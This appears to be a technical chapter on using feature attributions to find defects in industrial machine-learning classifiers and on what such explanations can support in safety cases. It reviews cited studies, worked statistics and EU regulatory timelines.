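Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, used attributions to find a fault in their own training set-up. They recorded the electric current of a single-board computer while it ran an image-recognition task. They trained a neural network to distinguish normal operation from a faulty cooling fan and from an inadequate power supply, using windows of 100 successive readings.

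Attributions to single readings would have been hard to interpret, as they were for the crimp curves. Jutte and Odyurt therefore split the signal into five components: the local average level, peaks, slow fluctuations, fast fluctuations, and the scale of the fluctuations. Five components have only 32 possible combinations, so they could compute the Shapley values exactly. They filled in absent components from training recordings made on the same type of processor core with the same number of rounds.

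The network was 83.78% accurate, and the level was the most influential component. The level's attribution dropped where the network made mistakes. Most of the mistakes were between normal operation and the faulty fan, whose current levels overlapped. Normal operation was more common between 0.680 and 0.685, and the faulty fan between 0.685 and 0.700. A window that contains only one level in this range gives the network little information for distinguishing the two, so Jutte and Odyurt guessed that a longer window with several levels would help.

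| Window | Accuracy | Standard deviation of the level's attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 readings | 83.78% | 0.178 |
| 200 readings | 87.9% | 0.170 |
| 400 readings | 92.3% | 0.155 |

The longest window cut the error rate by more than half, and the level's attribution rose and became steadier, as Jutte and Odyurt had predicted. The result is probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose the change after looking at mistakes in the test data and then measured the improvement on the same data. The test data came from six recordings, and neighbouring windows are nearly identical because a new one starts every ten readings.

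A simple search over window lengths would probably have found the same improvement. Jutte and Odyurt prefer their method because it gives a reason for the change. The reason has some practical value, since if levels are what matters, an engineer can estimate the window length needed from how often the level changes.

### Sensors with unusual rankings

Identical devices should use their inputs in similar ways, so an analyst can check each one against the others. In *Detection of Sensor-To-Sensor Variations Using Explainable AI*, Seifi, Schober and colleagues (2023) apply this to graphene gas sensors, which are hard to manufacture consistently. They simulated several sensors in one chamber and changed the response of five. A neural network estimated the ozone concentration from features of each sensor's signal, such as its resistance, slope and distortion.

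Seifi and colleagues averaged the absolute attributions over time to get one list of values per sensor. They then compared the lists of every two sensors by their Euclidean distance,

$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_j \left(I_j^A-I_j^B\right)^2},$$

where $I_j^A$ is the mean absolute attribution of feature $j$ for sensor $A$. Sensors far from the others counted as outliers. The Euclidean distance separated normal from deviating sensors more clearly than the correlation or the cosine similarity. This is understandable if a weak sensor gets smaller attributions for all its features, since the other two measures ignore a change of overall scale.

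The method identified the altered sensors in the training data, and Seifi and colleagues retrained the network without them. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in parts per billion of ozone, averaged over six training runs.

| Ozone profile | Test error with all sensors | Test error after removal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 8.2 | 5.6 | 293 s to 186 s |
| Realistic | 14 | 13 | 303 s to 222 s |

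The gain was large for the artificial profile and small for the realistic one, where the error on the training data rose from 7.8 to 9.4. In a separate application, they searched the test data for deviating sensors and report detecting deviations down to 5–10% of the normal response.

Because these were simulations, Seifi and colleagues knew exactly which sensors were abnormal, an advantage that factories rarely have. But all the sensors measured the same gas at the same time, so comparing their raw signals might have identified the same outliers with less computation. Attributions could add more when devices work under different conditions and engineers can't compare their readings directly, but those conditions can also change the rankings. Seifi and colleagues also warn that the network's explanations need caution where its predictions are inaccurate.

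### Explaining the error instead of the score

A score attribution does not involve the real outcome, so it looks the same whether a prediction is right or wrong. Once labels arrive, an analyst can explain the loss instead, a number that measures how wrong each prediction was. For a classifier with log-odds score $f$, the usual loss is $\ln(1+e^{-f})$ if the machine fails and $\ln(1+e^{f})$ if it does not. The value function becomes

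$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\bigl(y,\,f(x_S,\,b^k_{\bar S})\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the real outcome, $\ell$ is the loss and $b^1,\dots,b^K$ are the background cases, as before. A negative attribution means that the variable made this prediction more accurate, and a positive one that it made it less accurate.

The three-sensor machine from the beginning shows the difference. Suppose we compare its score of 1 with a single reference machine's score of −4. Temperature alone would raise the reference score to −2 and vibration alone would raise it to −3, while pressure has no effect.

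| Quantity explained | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Score, whatever happens | 3 | 2 |
| Loss, if the machine fails | −2.31 | −1.39 |
| Loss, if it does not fail | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Both sensors reduced the error if the alarm was right and increased it if the alarm was false. One case is weak evidence of a sensor's quality, but the sensor's average effect on the error over many cases shows whether it helps. The loss, like a boosted classifier's probability, is not a sum over trees, so the analyst may need to estimate its attributions by sampling.

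The best-known demonstration is in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020; earlier version titled *Explainable AI for Trees*). Lundberg, Erion and colleagues explain the squared error of a model that predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital for an upcoming procedure. Using data on 147,000 procedures and 2,185 variables, they trained boosted trees on the first year and simulated three years of use.

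Partway through those three years, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but it clearly changed the loss attribution of the room 6 variable. Using the same method, they also found two problems they had not planted. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the variable for general anaesthesia briefly increased the error sharply, which they traced to a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's records system. The variable for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, was useful at first but gradually made the predictions worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the procedures to treat it took.

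This last case is drift, a change over time in the data or in its relation to the outcome. The trend was far too strong to be chance ($p=5.4\times10^{-19}$). The researchers knew which variable to look at for the room swap, so the experiment shows that the signal was there, but not that somebody monitoring 2,185 variables would have noticed it.

Some invented numbers show why splitting the error helps. Suppose the loss varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 2, and a pair of swapped machine codes raises its average by 0.02. The average over 1,000 cases has a standard error of 0.063, so the increase is too small to detect. If the machine code's own loss attribution has a standard deviation of only 0.1, its standard error is 0.003, and the same increase is more than six standard errors. However, with 2,185 variables and an alarm set at three standard errors, about six variables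 would trigger false alarms by chance at every check.

Two features of factory data make loss attribution harder than in the hospital. Faults are rare, so 1,000 parts from a line like Bosch's include only about six failures, and the analyst has to average failures and good parts separately over a long period. Alarms can also change the labels. If a mechanic replaces a worn valve because of an alarm, the truck does not break down, and a record based only on breakdowns counts the alarm as false. The loss attributions would then show the sensors that prevented the breakdown as increasing the model's loss. To avoid this, the mechanic has to record the condition of the removed valve.

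Examining errors alongside attributions can also reveal when a model relies too heavily on one variable, though the interpretation needs care. In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) examined a boosted-tree model of credit card defaults that depended mainly on whether the customer's latest payment was late. It made large errors when customers with a late payment did not default or customers who paid on time did. Hall and colleagues conclude that the model was explainable but probably not trustworthy.

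Even a perfect model would make some errors of this kind. If 70% of customers who have made a late payment go on to default, the right prediction for them is 70%, and the 30% who don't default will produce large errors. A better test for overuse is whether the predicted default rate in each group matches the actual rate.

### Before the labels arrive

An end-of-line test may come weeks after the process that caused a defect, so engineers would like earlier warning. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* proposes explaining the model's uncertainty. The researchers shift the test inputs by five standard deviations, estimate the model's uncertainty about each shifted case, and train a second model to predict it. The second model's Shapley values show which variables contribute most to the uncertainty. These variables suggest a plausible source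 of trouble, but only if high uncertainty goes together with real errors. Five standard deviations is also a much larger shift than a slowly ageing sensor would cause.

In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) instead estimate how much a shift in the inputs has changed the model's performance and divide that change among input characteristics. Their method combines Shapley values with optimal transport, which matches one set of cases to another so that the total difference between matched cases is as small as possible. They present the results as potential root causes of the deterioration.

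Neither method can detect a change that leaves the inputs unchanged. If a new tool coating makes parts tolerate heat better, the temperature readings stay the same while their relation to defects changes, and detecting that change requires labels.

### Two cases from industrial equipment

Kuk, Bobek and colleagues (2023) studied data from ArcelorMittal's hot-rolling mill in Krakow, which heats steel slabs to about 1,200 °C and rolls them thinner, in *Feature importances as a tool for root cause analysis in time-series events*. Because the 14,443 cases had no fault labels, they used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case and tries to rebuild it, and labelled the 1% of cases it rebuilt worst as anomalies. They then trained a boosted-tree classifier on 35 variables to recognise these anomalies and explained it with SHAP.

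In the four anomalies shown, attributions grew before the anomaly began. They grew for temperature sensors in three of the anomalies, for stress in two and for torque in one. An expert from the company confirmed that temperature is the most important factor in the process and may speed up wear.

This could give operators an early warning and a place to look, but the evidence for a root cause is weak. The threshold would label about 144 cases as anomalies even if nothing had gone wrong in the mill. Attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the average, so when the score rises ahead of an anomaly, some attributions must rise too. The expert's opinion about temperature would fit almost any anomaly in hot rolling, and the paper reports no inspection or repair.

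Anneken, Veerappa and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for sensor-based sorting systems*, had more control over the fault. Their laboratory-scale machine separates red brick from white sand-lime brick with a row of 32 air nozzles, and it counts how often each nozzle fires in five seconds. They covered normal operation and scenarios in which the feeder spread the material unevenly or delivered too much. An autoencoder detected the anomalies in 605 samples.

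Across the training data, the nozzles near the two edges of the belt had the largest attributions. Anneken and colleagues suggest that the belt was tilted, the feeder was faulty or some nozzles had failed to fire. Each of these reasonable hypotheses calls for a different repair, and the attributions don't show which is correct. In the anomaly they examine most closely, the raw counts are clearer than the attributions, since they show that the first 12 nozzles had fired and the other 20 had not.

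The attributions also describe a second neural network that Anneken and colleagues trained to imitate the autoencoder. It had a fidelity of 0.86, so its output presumably differed from the autoencoder's in about one case in seven. An engineer could instead check how badly the autoencoder reconstructed each nozzle's count, which needs no second network.

### From an odd attribution to a repair

Suppose oil temperature suddenly becomes the largest attribution for a press's alarms. The engineer should first repeat the calculation with the stability checks described earlier, and find when the change began and which machines it affects. Comparing correct and incorrect predictions also helps. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a 2025 checklist for medical systems, recommends calculating how often each top variable appears among true alarms, false alarms, missed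 cases and correct all-clears, along with its mean and standard deviation. It warns that the same variables may rank highest in all four groups.

The next step is to write down several hypotheses and what each predicts. If the oil is hot, a second thermometer should also show a high temperature. If the sensor is failing, only its reading should look odd. If new software changed the unit of measurement, the readings should shift on every press that uses it, from the same day. If somebody retrained the classifier, the readings may not have changed.

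The engineer can then compare the number that the classifier received with the raw signal, taken from the sensor's own record because the prepared data table may contain filled-in or rescaled values. If the two differ, the defect is in the data pipeline and nobody needs to open the press.

Maintenance logs can show who replaced a sensor or changed a setting, but an entry can easily match a date by coincidence. With three unrelated jobs a week, the chance that at least one falls within two and a half days of any given date is nearly 90%. An entry is better evidence if it concerns the right part and the engineer worked out the date from the signal before checking the log.

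Swapping the suspect sensor with one from a healthy press is a good test before an expensive repair. If the odd readings move to the other press, the sensor or its calibration is at fault. If they stay, the cause is in the press, its wiring or its software. During any repair, the engineer should change one thing at a time and leave the classifier unchanged, because retraining can hide the odd attribution without removing the defect.

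After the repair, the engineer repeats the original measurement. The reading should agree with an independent thermometer, the attribution should return to its usual range, and false alarms or missed faults should become rarer in later cases. A normal attribution alone is weak evidence that the repair worked, since deleting the column would also lower the attribution, to zero. The stored readings from the affected period also have to be corrected or marked, or the next classifier will learn from the faulty ones.

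Until this is finished, operators should treat the alarm as real. A warning can be correct even if its explanation looks strange, especially when no sensor directly measures the cause of the fault.

### What engineers are likely to miss

Finding defects this way depends on somebody noticing that an attribution is odd. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether three kinds of explanation, including attributions, would reveal a model's reliance on an artefact to a user who did not know what to look for. They added known artefacts to the training data so that the models demonstrably relied on them. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

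Leaks can be easier to spot in a factory table than in an image, because a column called "batch number" stands out at the top of a list of attributions. Other leaks are harder to notice, like the blurred background. If technicians recalibrate a pressure gauge just before they retest suspect parts, a slight offset in the pressure reading can reveal the label, and a high attribution for pressure would not look suspicious.

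*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown artefacts, and offers a way to compare different types of method on this task. Even if a method's output contains information about an artefact, a person still has to recognise it in a chart.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to see how they used SHAP and a tool for inherently interpretable models to find common problems in data and models. The participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Process engineers would probably understand the charts less well than these data scientists did, though they would know more about the plant.

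Tools have since gained interactive features that may help, such as counterfactual analysis, in which a user changes an input and sees the effect on the prediction (Kaur, 2024). This makes it easier to test a suspicion, but the user must already have one.

A plant can test how well its own staff find defects using attributions. An analyst could prepare 20 clean copies of the data and 20 copies that each have a planted defect, such as a changed unit or two swapped machine codes. Engineers who don't know which is which would look for problems using the attributions, while a second group would use only ordinary plots of the data. Even if the first group found all 20 defects, the true miss rate for defects of this kind could be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The clean copies would show how many needless investigations result from using the attributions.

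Some defects have no effect on the attributions. If the classifier ignores the second sensor on a bearing, that sensor can be broken for years and its marginal attribution will stay at zero. The attributions also won't show that a thermometer has always read 10 degrees too high. With a linear score, the error raises the reading $x_i$ and the average $\mu_i$ equally, so it cancels out of $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$.

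Even a defect that affects the classifier will be found only if somebody examines a case where it does. If it affects one case in a hundred, a random sample of 20 explanations has an 18% chance of including an affected case, and a sample of 100 has a 63% chance. Engineers who open explanations only when an alarm goes off will miss the most dangerous defects, such as the −999 that lowers the score so far that no alarm can occur. To catch these, they also need to review some cases without alarms and every fault that the classifier missed.

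## Deciding what attributions can support in a safety case

An engineer who uses attributions to look for defects can tolerate some errors, because an unnecessary inspection wastes only time and money. Errors matter more in a safety case, because an assessor or regulator relies on it to decide whether the classifier may go into service. Each piece of evidence therefore has to support the specific claim it accompanies.

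*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument connects the evidence to the claim. Attributions are evidence about how a classifier arrives at its score. To use them in a safety case, the engineer needs an argument that leads from the score to a claim about safety, and for some claims there is no such argument.

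### Six claims about a truck monitor

The broad claim for the truck monitor described at the beginning was that trucks of certain models, with a certain workshop schedule, do not stay on the road with a failing air-pressure system. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses requirements of this kind as a contract: whenever the inputs meet a set of assumptions, the output must meet a set of guarantees. For the monitor, the assumptions might be that the truck is one of the listed models and that its sensors have passed their self-test. The guarantee might be that a failing component triggers an alarm at the next daily check. Nobody can prove this for every possible input, so the requirement becomes a probability:

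$$P(\text{guarantee holds}\mid\text{assumptions hold})\ge AC$$

Here $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the lowest probability that counts as safe enough.

Burton divides the evidence into four categories: direct measurement of the failure rate, evaluation of the model's weaknesses, measures that catch errors during operation, and improvements to the design. He puts explanations in the second category and warns that they may not directly measure the properties that lead to errors, although they can increase confidence in other tests. The table makes a similar distinction for six narrower claims. Direct evidence measures the claimed property, while supporting evidence makes the claim more credible but cannot establish it alone.

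| Claim | What attributions contribute | What else the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| The data are sound | Supporting evidence | Calibration records, a second check of the labels, a comparison with trucks in service |
| The model relies on plausible variables | Direct evidence of what moves the score, none of what causes faults | A list of plausible variables written in advance, tests with changed inputs |
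| Missed faults are rare enough | None | Enough independent faults that played no part in development |
| Behaviour holds outside the test data | None, though they can suggest tests | Tests with changed inputs, calculated bounds, limits on use |
| Operators can catch errors | Supporting evidence at most | A trial with the people who will use the monitor |
| Changes in use are noticed | Supporting evidence | Detection rates for planted changes, new labels, a fallback |

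### The data and the variables

Attributions can expose a leak, a changed unit or a stuck sensor. Finding none of these is weaker evidence, and counts for little unless the plant's engineers have deliberately introduced such defects and shown that the same search finds them. Such a search also can't reveal some gaps in the data. Scania's training file contains no healthy trucks, yet nearly every truck that a monitor checks in service will be healthy. Attributions computed on this file would look the same even if the classifier raised an alarm on every healthy truck. An engineer can find this gap by reading the documentation.

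Test data can also be correct but come from a different mix of trucks than the fleet. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of faults in mild climates and 6% in cold ones. If cold climates account for 10% of faults in the test data but 40% in the fleet, the miss rate is 1.5% on the test data and 3% in the fleet.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aircraft, railway and car industries, treats proving that data represent the conditions of use as an open problem. Delseny and colleagues considered requiring this proof only for the test data, but the idea remained controversial among them. It would risk discovering weak training data late and would remove one level of checking.

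For the second claim, exact marginal attributions are direct evidence of which readings move the score away from its average. The claim has to be equally specific. For example, brake engineers might list the plausible variables before seeing any results, and the claim could be that these variables account for at least 90% of the total absolute attribution on failed trucks. The safety case should also state the background data, the output scale and the cases averaged, since each can change this figure. If the assessor asks about a failed sensor, the engineer should instead rerun the classifier with the failed reading, as with the two bearing sensors.

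A classifier can rely on plausible variables and still be inaccurate. For example, a monitor that used only air pressure would look sensible, but it would miss slow leaks if it raised the alarm only at very low pressure.

### How many faults the test needs

If the classifier misses a fault with probability $p$, the chance that it catches $n$ independent faults in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

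$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Faults tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the share missed |
|---|---|
| 35 (a third of SECOM's failures) | 8.2% |
| 104 (all of SECOM's) | 2.8% |
| 1,000 (all in Scania's training file) | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 6,879 (all in Bosch's training file) | 0.04% |

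These are best cases, because testing on all of SECOM's failures would leave none for training, and the donors' best baseline missed about 41% of them. To claim that the classifier misses at most 0.1% of faults, the engineer needs to test it on about 3,000 faults without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. Collecting 3,000 failures would take about 45,000 units at SECOM's failure rate and more than half a million parts at Bosch's. A monitor that raised an alarm for every truck would never miss a fault, so the safety case also needs a limit on false alarms.

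Faults with the same origin provide less evidence than independent faults. Suppose the 3,000 faults came from 60 bad deliveries of valves, and the classifier caught either all or none of the faults from each delivery. The test then has only 60 independent results, which gives an upper bound of about 5%. Rare kinds of fault also need to be counted separately. If only five of the 3,000 faults were cracked pipes, catching all five leaves an upper bound of 45% for cracked pipes.

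Explaining these cases does not lower any of the bounds. The calculation uses only the classifier and readings the engineer already has, so it adds no new fault to $n$. Even with convincing explanations of all 104 SECOM failures, the bound would still be 2.8%.

However, explanations can raise the bound. If they show that the classifier caught 20 of the 104 failures only because of a leak in the data, those 20 no longer count, and the bound for the remaining 84 is 3.5%. The engineer will probably remove the leak and retrain, and must then test the new classifier on new faults, because the old ones influenced its design. Burton says that understanding the causes and distribution of errors increases confidence in an estimated failure rate. An engineer can use this understanding to choose test cases that cover more kinds of fault, but someone still has to collect the faults.

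A backup can reduce the number of test faults needed to support a given miss rate. If the classifier misses none of 300 faults, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. If a separate pressure switch catches at least 90% of the faults that the classifier misses, the two together miss at most 0.1% of faults. Burton calls the proportion of errors that such a measure detects its "diagnostic coverage".

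The switch's 90% detection rate has to hold for faults that the classifier misses, and these may also be the hardest for the switch to detect, especially if both use the same sensor. To demonstrate this rate, the switch must detect 29 such faults in a row, so the engineers may have to create them on a test rig. If each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, the combined bound has at least 90% confidence.

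### Inferring the response to new readings

Engineers may also hope to use attributions to predict how the monitor will respond to readings absent from the test data. For example, two classifiers might score a truck by the temperature of its air compressor.

| Compressor temperature | Score of classifier A | Score of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 °C | −4 | −4 |
| 80 to 90 °C | 1 | 1 |
| Above 90 °C | 4 | −4 |

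For a truck at 85 °C, compared with a reference truck at 60 °C, temperature gets an attribution of 5 in both classifiers. But if the compressor heats up to 95 °C, A's fault score rises, while B turns the alarm off. The attribution doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the scores at 60 and 85 °C. Adding hotter trucks to the background data would give the two classifiers different attributions, but adjusting B's score at other background temperatures could make them equal again.

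*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the total gain, a property also called efficiency. Linear means that when the score is a sum of separate functions of single variables, each variable's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

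The theorem also has two conditions. First, the variable must be able to vary continuously around its current reading, and some of the background data must lie outside the range the engineer is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

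Suppose the engineer has to decide from the attributions whether the score rises or falls as the temperature increases. The sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling score, and the specificity is the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 50% for both. So no rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing, either about whether the score responds at all or about the direction of the response. The proof shows that any attribution can occur with any local behaviour, so someone could build a model whose explanations mislead.

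This is a worst-case result, and some attributions can still be informative. For a linear score, they reveal the response. The engineer can also rule out some of the bad cases in advance by training the classifier so that its score never falls as temperature rises, which would exclude classifier B. The theorem does not formally cover boosted trees, because their scores move in steps and cannot exactly reproduce a sloping line, but the example above shows that they can have the same problem.

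Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average behaviour. For a simple family of one-variable curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the response in a quarter to a half of cases. They then trained ten small neural networks on each of five public data tables, such as credit applications and abalone measurements. For 20 cases per table, they moved one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and compared the real change in output with the change inferred from the attributions.

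SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME, which describe the model's behavior near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on these tables, but not reliably. The study included no industrial data and no tree ensembles, so it does not show how often SHAP would mislead an engineer about a boosted-tree monitor.

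Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly with changed inputs. Boosted trees make this especially easy, because the score can change only at a threshold used by one of the trees. If the trees use 200 different thresholds for compressor temperature, 201 runs show how one truck's score responds to every possible value of that reading. Covering every combination takes 40,401 runs for two sensors with 200 thresholds each, and about $10^{23}$ for ten.

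An assumption about how fast the score can change makes larger tests feasible. In an example with ten variables, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of models whose output changes by over 1% when the inputs change by up to 5%. At ten microseconds per run, these runs would take a fifth of a second.

### What calculated guarantees cover

Engineers who want a guarantee over many inputs at once can compare the classifier with one they already trust. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the maximum deviation as

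$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}} D\bigl(f(x),f_0(x)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the new model, $f_0$ is the trusted reference model and $D$ measures the difference between their outputs. The certification set $\mathcal{C}$ should contain every input that the model might conceivably receive, however unlikely. The reference could be a decision tree that process engineers have checked. Wei and colleagues report that engineers in semiconductor factories typically want such trees because they are comfortable explaining them to their superiors.

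Suppose the reference tree gives a fault probability of 0.90 to hot compressors and 0.05 to cool ones. A new tree gives 0.90 to compressors that vibrate strongly and 0.02 to the rest. Across the four combinations of heat and vibration, the trees differ most, by 0.88, for a compressor that is hot but hardly vibrates. The calculation finds this combination even if no truck in the test data had it.

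The method computes the maximum deviation exactly when both models are decision trees, and also for certain models that add up separate functions of the variables. For an ensemble of trees compared with a single reference tree, it gives upper and lower bounds, which are valid even if an engineer stops the search early. The paper offers no method tailored to neural networks.

The guarantee is only as good as the reference, because two models that both miss slow leaks may never differ by much. A large deviation is also not necessarily a fault in the new model. In a mortgage example from Wei and colleagues, the new model distinguished sensibly between applicants to whom the reference gave the same, rather uncertain probability. In another of their examples, the search automatically led them to a strange dip in a model's response to capital losses. The search therefore works well both for finding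 cases that experts should examine and for calculating a bound.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give a guarantee for the explanation itself. They keep the top-ranked variables, set the others to zero and record the predicted class. They then restore up to $r$ of the other variables, chosen at random. The stability rate is the proportion of these additions that leave the predicted class unchanged.

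To estimate this rate to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, they need

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random additions, or 738 for an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. A simpler test uses the same arithmetic as the bound on missed faults. If 59 random additions all leave the class unchanged, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of the possible additions would change it. Running a classifier 59 times may take less than a millisecond, whereas collecting 59 faults could take a year.

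A stable explanation can still omit an important sensor. Suppose an explanation includes three of SECOM's 590 variables and the test restores up to two of the other 587. There are 172,579 possible additions. If restoring one sensor always changes the class, the test with 59 samples will still miss it about 82% of the time, because only 587 of the additions include that sensor. Setting variables to zero is another weakness, because zero may be an impossible temperature or an ordinary valve position. Jin and colleagues evaluated the method on images and text. A factory would probably have to substitute reference readings for the zeros, and the guarantee would then depend on the choice of reference.

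Neither method gives a bound on missed faults. A monitor can stay close to its reference and have stable explanations while missing the same kind of fault every time.

### Operators and changes in use

Whether an explanation helps someone catch errors depends on how much time they have. Delseny and colleagues point out that an operator who suddenly has to take over needs to know what the system does, where its limits are and which actions remain possible. The operator doesn't need to understand the model's internal logic, and doing so may even be counterproductive. A driver whose brakes are losing air therefore needs an instruction to stop safely, and three sensor names would only distract them.

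A mechanic in the workshop has more time and makes the final decision. This is closer to Delseny and colleagues' example of a doctor reviewing a computer's diagnosis, where they consider explanations essential. But the mechanic sees an explanation only after an alarm. If the monitor misses a fault, nobody gets a reason to look at the truck, so the safety case also needs routine inspections or another independent check.

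To measure the benefit of attributions, the operator could give mechanics genuine and false alarms in random order, with attributions for half of them. The trial should count both the genuine alarms the mechanics dismiss and the false ones they catch. The 3/n rule also applies here. To claim that mechanics dismiss at most 5% of genuine alarms, the trial needs at least 59 independent genuine alarms, with none dismissed.

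The claim that the operator will notice changes in use also needs a numerical target, such as detecting a 5-degree shift in any sensor within a week. A monitor that tracks attributions may help meet it, despite the blind spots described in the previous section. Engineers can test the monitor by adding shifts of different sizes to recorded data and counting how many it detects in time and how many false warnings it gives.

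Burton lists several measures for use during operation, including detectors for unfamiliar inputs, checks on whether the outputs are physically plausible, and a second calculation by another method. None of these is automatically reliable. For example, Delseny and colleagues cite a finding that some models designed to recognise familiar data assigned high probability to data from outside the training distribution.

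The case must also state what happens after a warning, for example that the truck returns to a fixed inspection schedule until engineers have found the cause. If they retrain the classifier, the old test results no longer describe the model in use. Lee and colleagues raise a similar problem with applications built on another company's language model, since the application's owner may not control changes to the model. A truck operator should therefore require the supplier to announce every new version and repeat the tests.

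### Explanations as safety evidence

There is debate about how much weight an assessor should give to explanations. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) sets out a reusable argument that a model is interpretable enough for its purpose. The engineer must show that the method provides the kind of explanation the purpose requires, that the explanation is faithful to the model, that it reaches the right people at the right time and place, and that they can understand its format.

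The truck monitor might use exact marginal attribution and send the results to the mechanic with the alarm. A message about the seventh bin of a histogram will mean little to the mechanic, so the engineer would have to translate it into a component or an operating condition.

Ward and Habli's own example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease using two neural networks. The first turns a scan into a map of tissue types, and the second makes a diagnosis from the map. Neither network is transparent, but clinicians can understand the map because making one is part of their normal procedure. A truck monitor could follow the same design, with one model estimating the leak rate and another using this estimate to decide whether to raise an alarm. A mechanic could then check the estimate by measuring the leak, whereas attributions can't be checked against the truck in this way.

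The purpose of an explanation also affects which method is suitable. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, notes that one project may have to explain accidents afterwards, while another, where any accident is unacceptable, may need enough transparency to predict the model's behaviour. Attributions are better suited to the first purpose, because an investigator has the actual readings and can rerun the classifier on them. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues is a serious obstacle to using attributions for prediction.

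*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) sets out how explanation methods contribute to a safety argument and concludes that they are valuable but not sufficient on their own. Ward and Habli also warn that even very faithful explanations can mislead. Several different explanations may be equally faithful, and small changes in the inputs can alter an explanation considerably.

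Cynthia Rudin took a stricter position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), recommending interpretable models instead. In Wei and colleagues' summary of her argument, an explanation added afterwards never fully matches the model that makes the predictions. An unusual case may therefore look harmless in the explanation and still cause serious trouble. A small decision tree avoids this problem because an engineer can read every rule that leads to an alarm.

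Delseny and colleagues are sceptical for a related reason. They accept that a precise and correct explanation would give a certification authority more confidence, but wrote in 2021 that concrete methods for proving an explanation correct were still lacking. This objection is weaker for Shapley values of tree ensembles, because analysts can compute them exactly and check the arithmetic. It is harder to show that a correct Shapley value answers the assessor's question. In the earlier example with a valve and a pressure switch, the exact attributions ranked the switch first even though changing it could not affect the score.

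Rudin's recommendation is most convincing when the simple model performs about as well as the complex one. If a small test set cannot show a difference between them, there is little reason to accept a model that nobody can read. But simple models sometimes miss important patterns. At Hitachi ABB, a single decision tree made one of the harmful machines appear harmless, while the boosted trees helped the engineers find it. If a complex monitor clearly catches more faults, an operator could use it and keep a checked decision tree as the reference for calculating the maximum deviation. A readable model needs as many test faults as a complex one, because the 3/n calculation is the same for both.

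### What current rules require

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools. Attributions could help a supplier to meet both articles, although the Act does not prescribe SHAP or any other method. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which calls for measured performance, and the instructions must state the accuracy.

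The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. For trucks, however, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the rules on vehicle approval. A classifier that only sorts defective chips would normally not count as high-risk.

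The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear whether this wording covers a classifier that stops learning before the manufacturer installs it. Machine builders should read the regulation together with the amended AI Act, since both deal with safety components that use machine learning.

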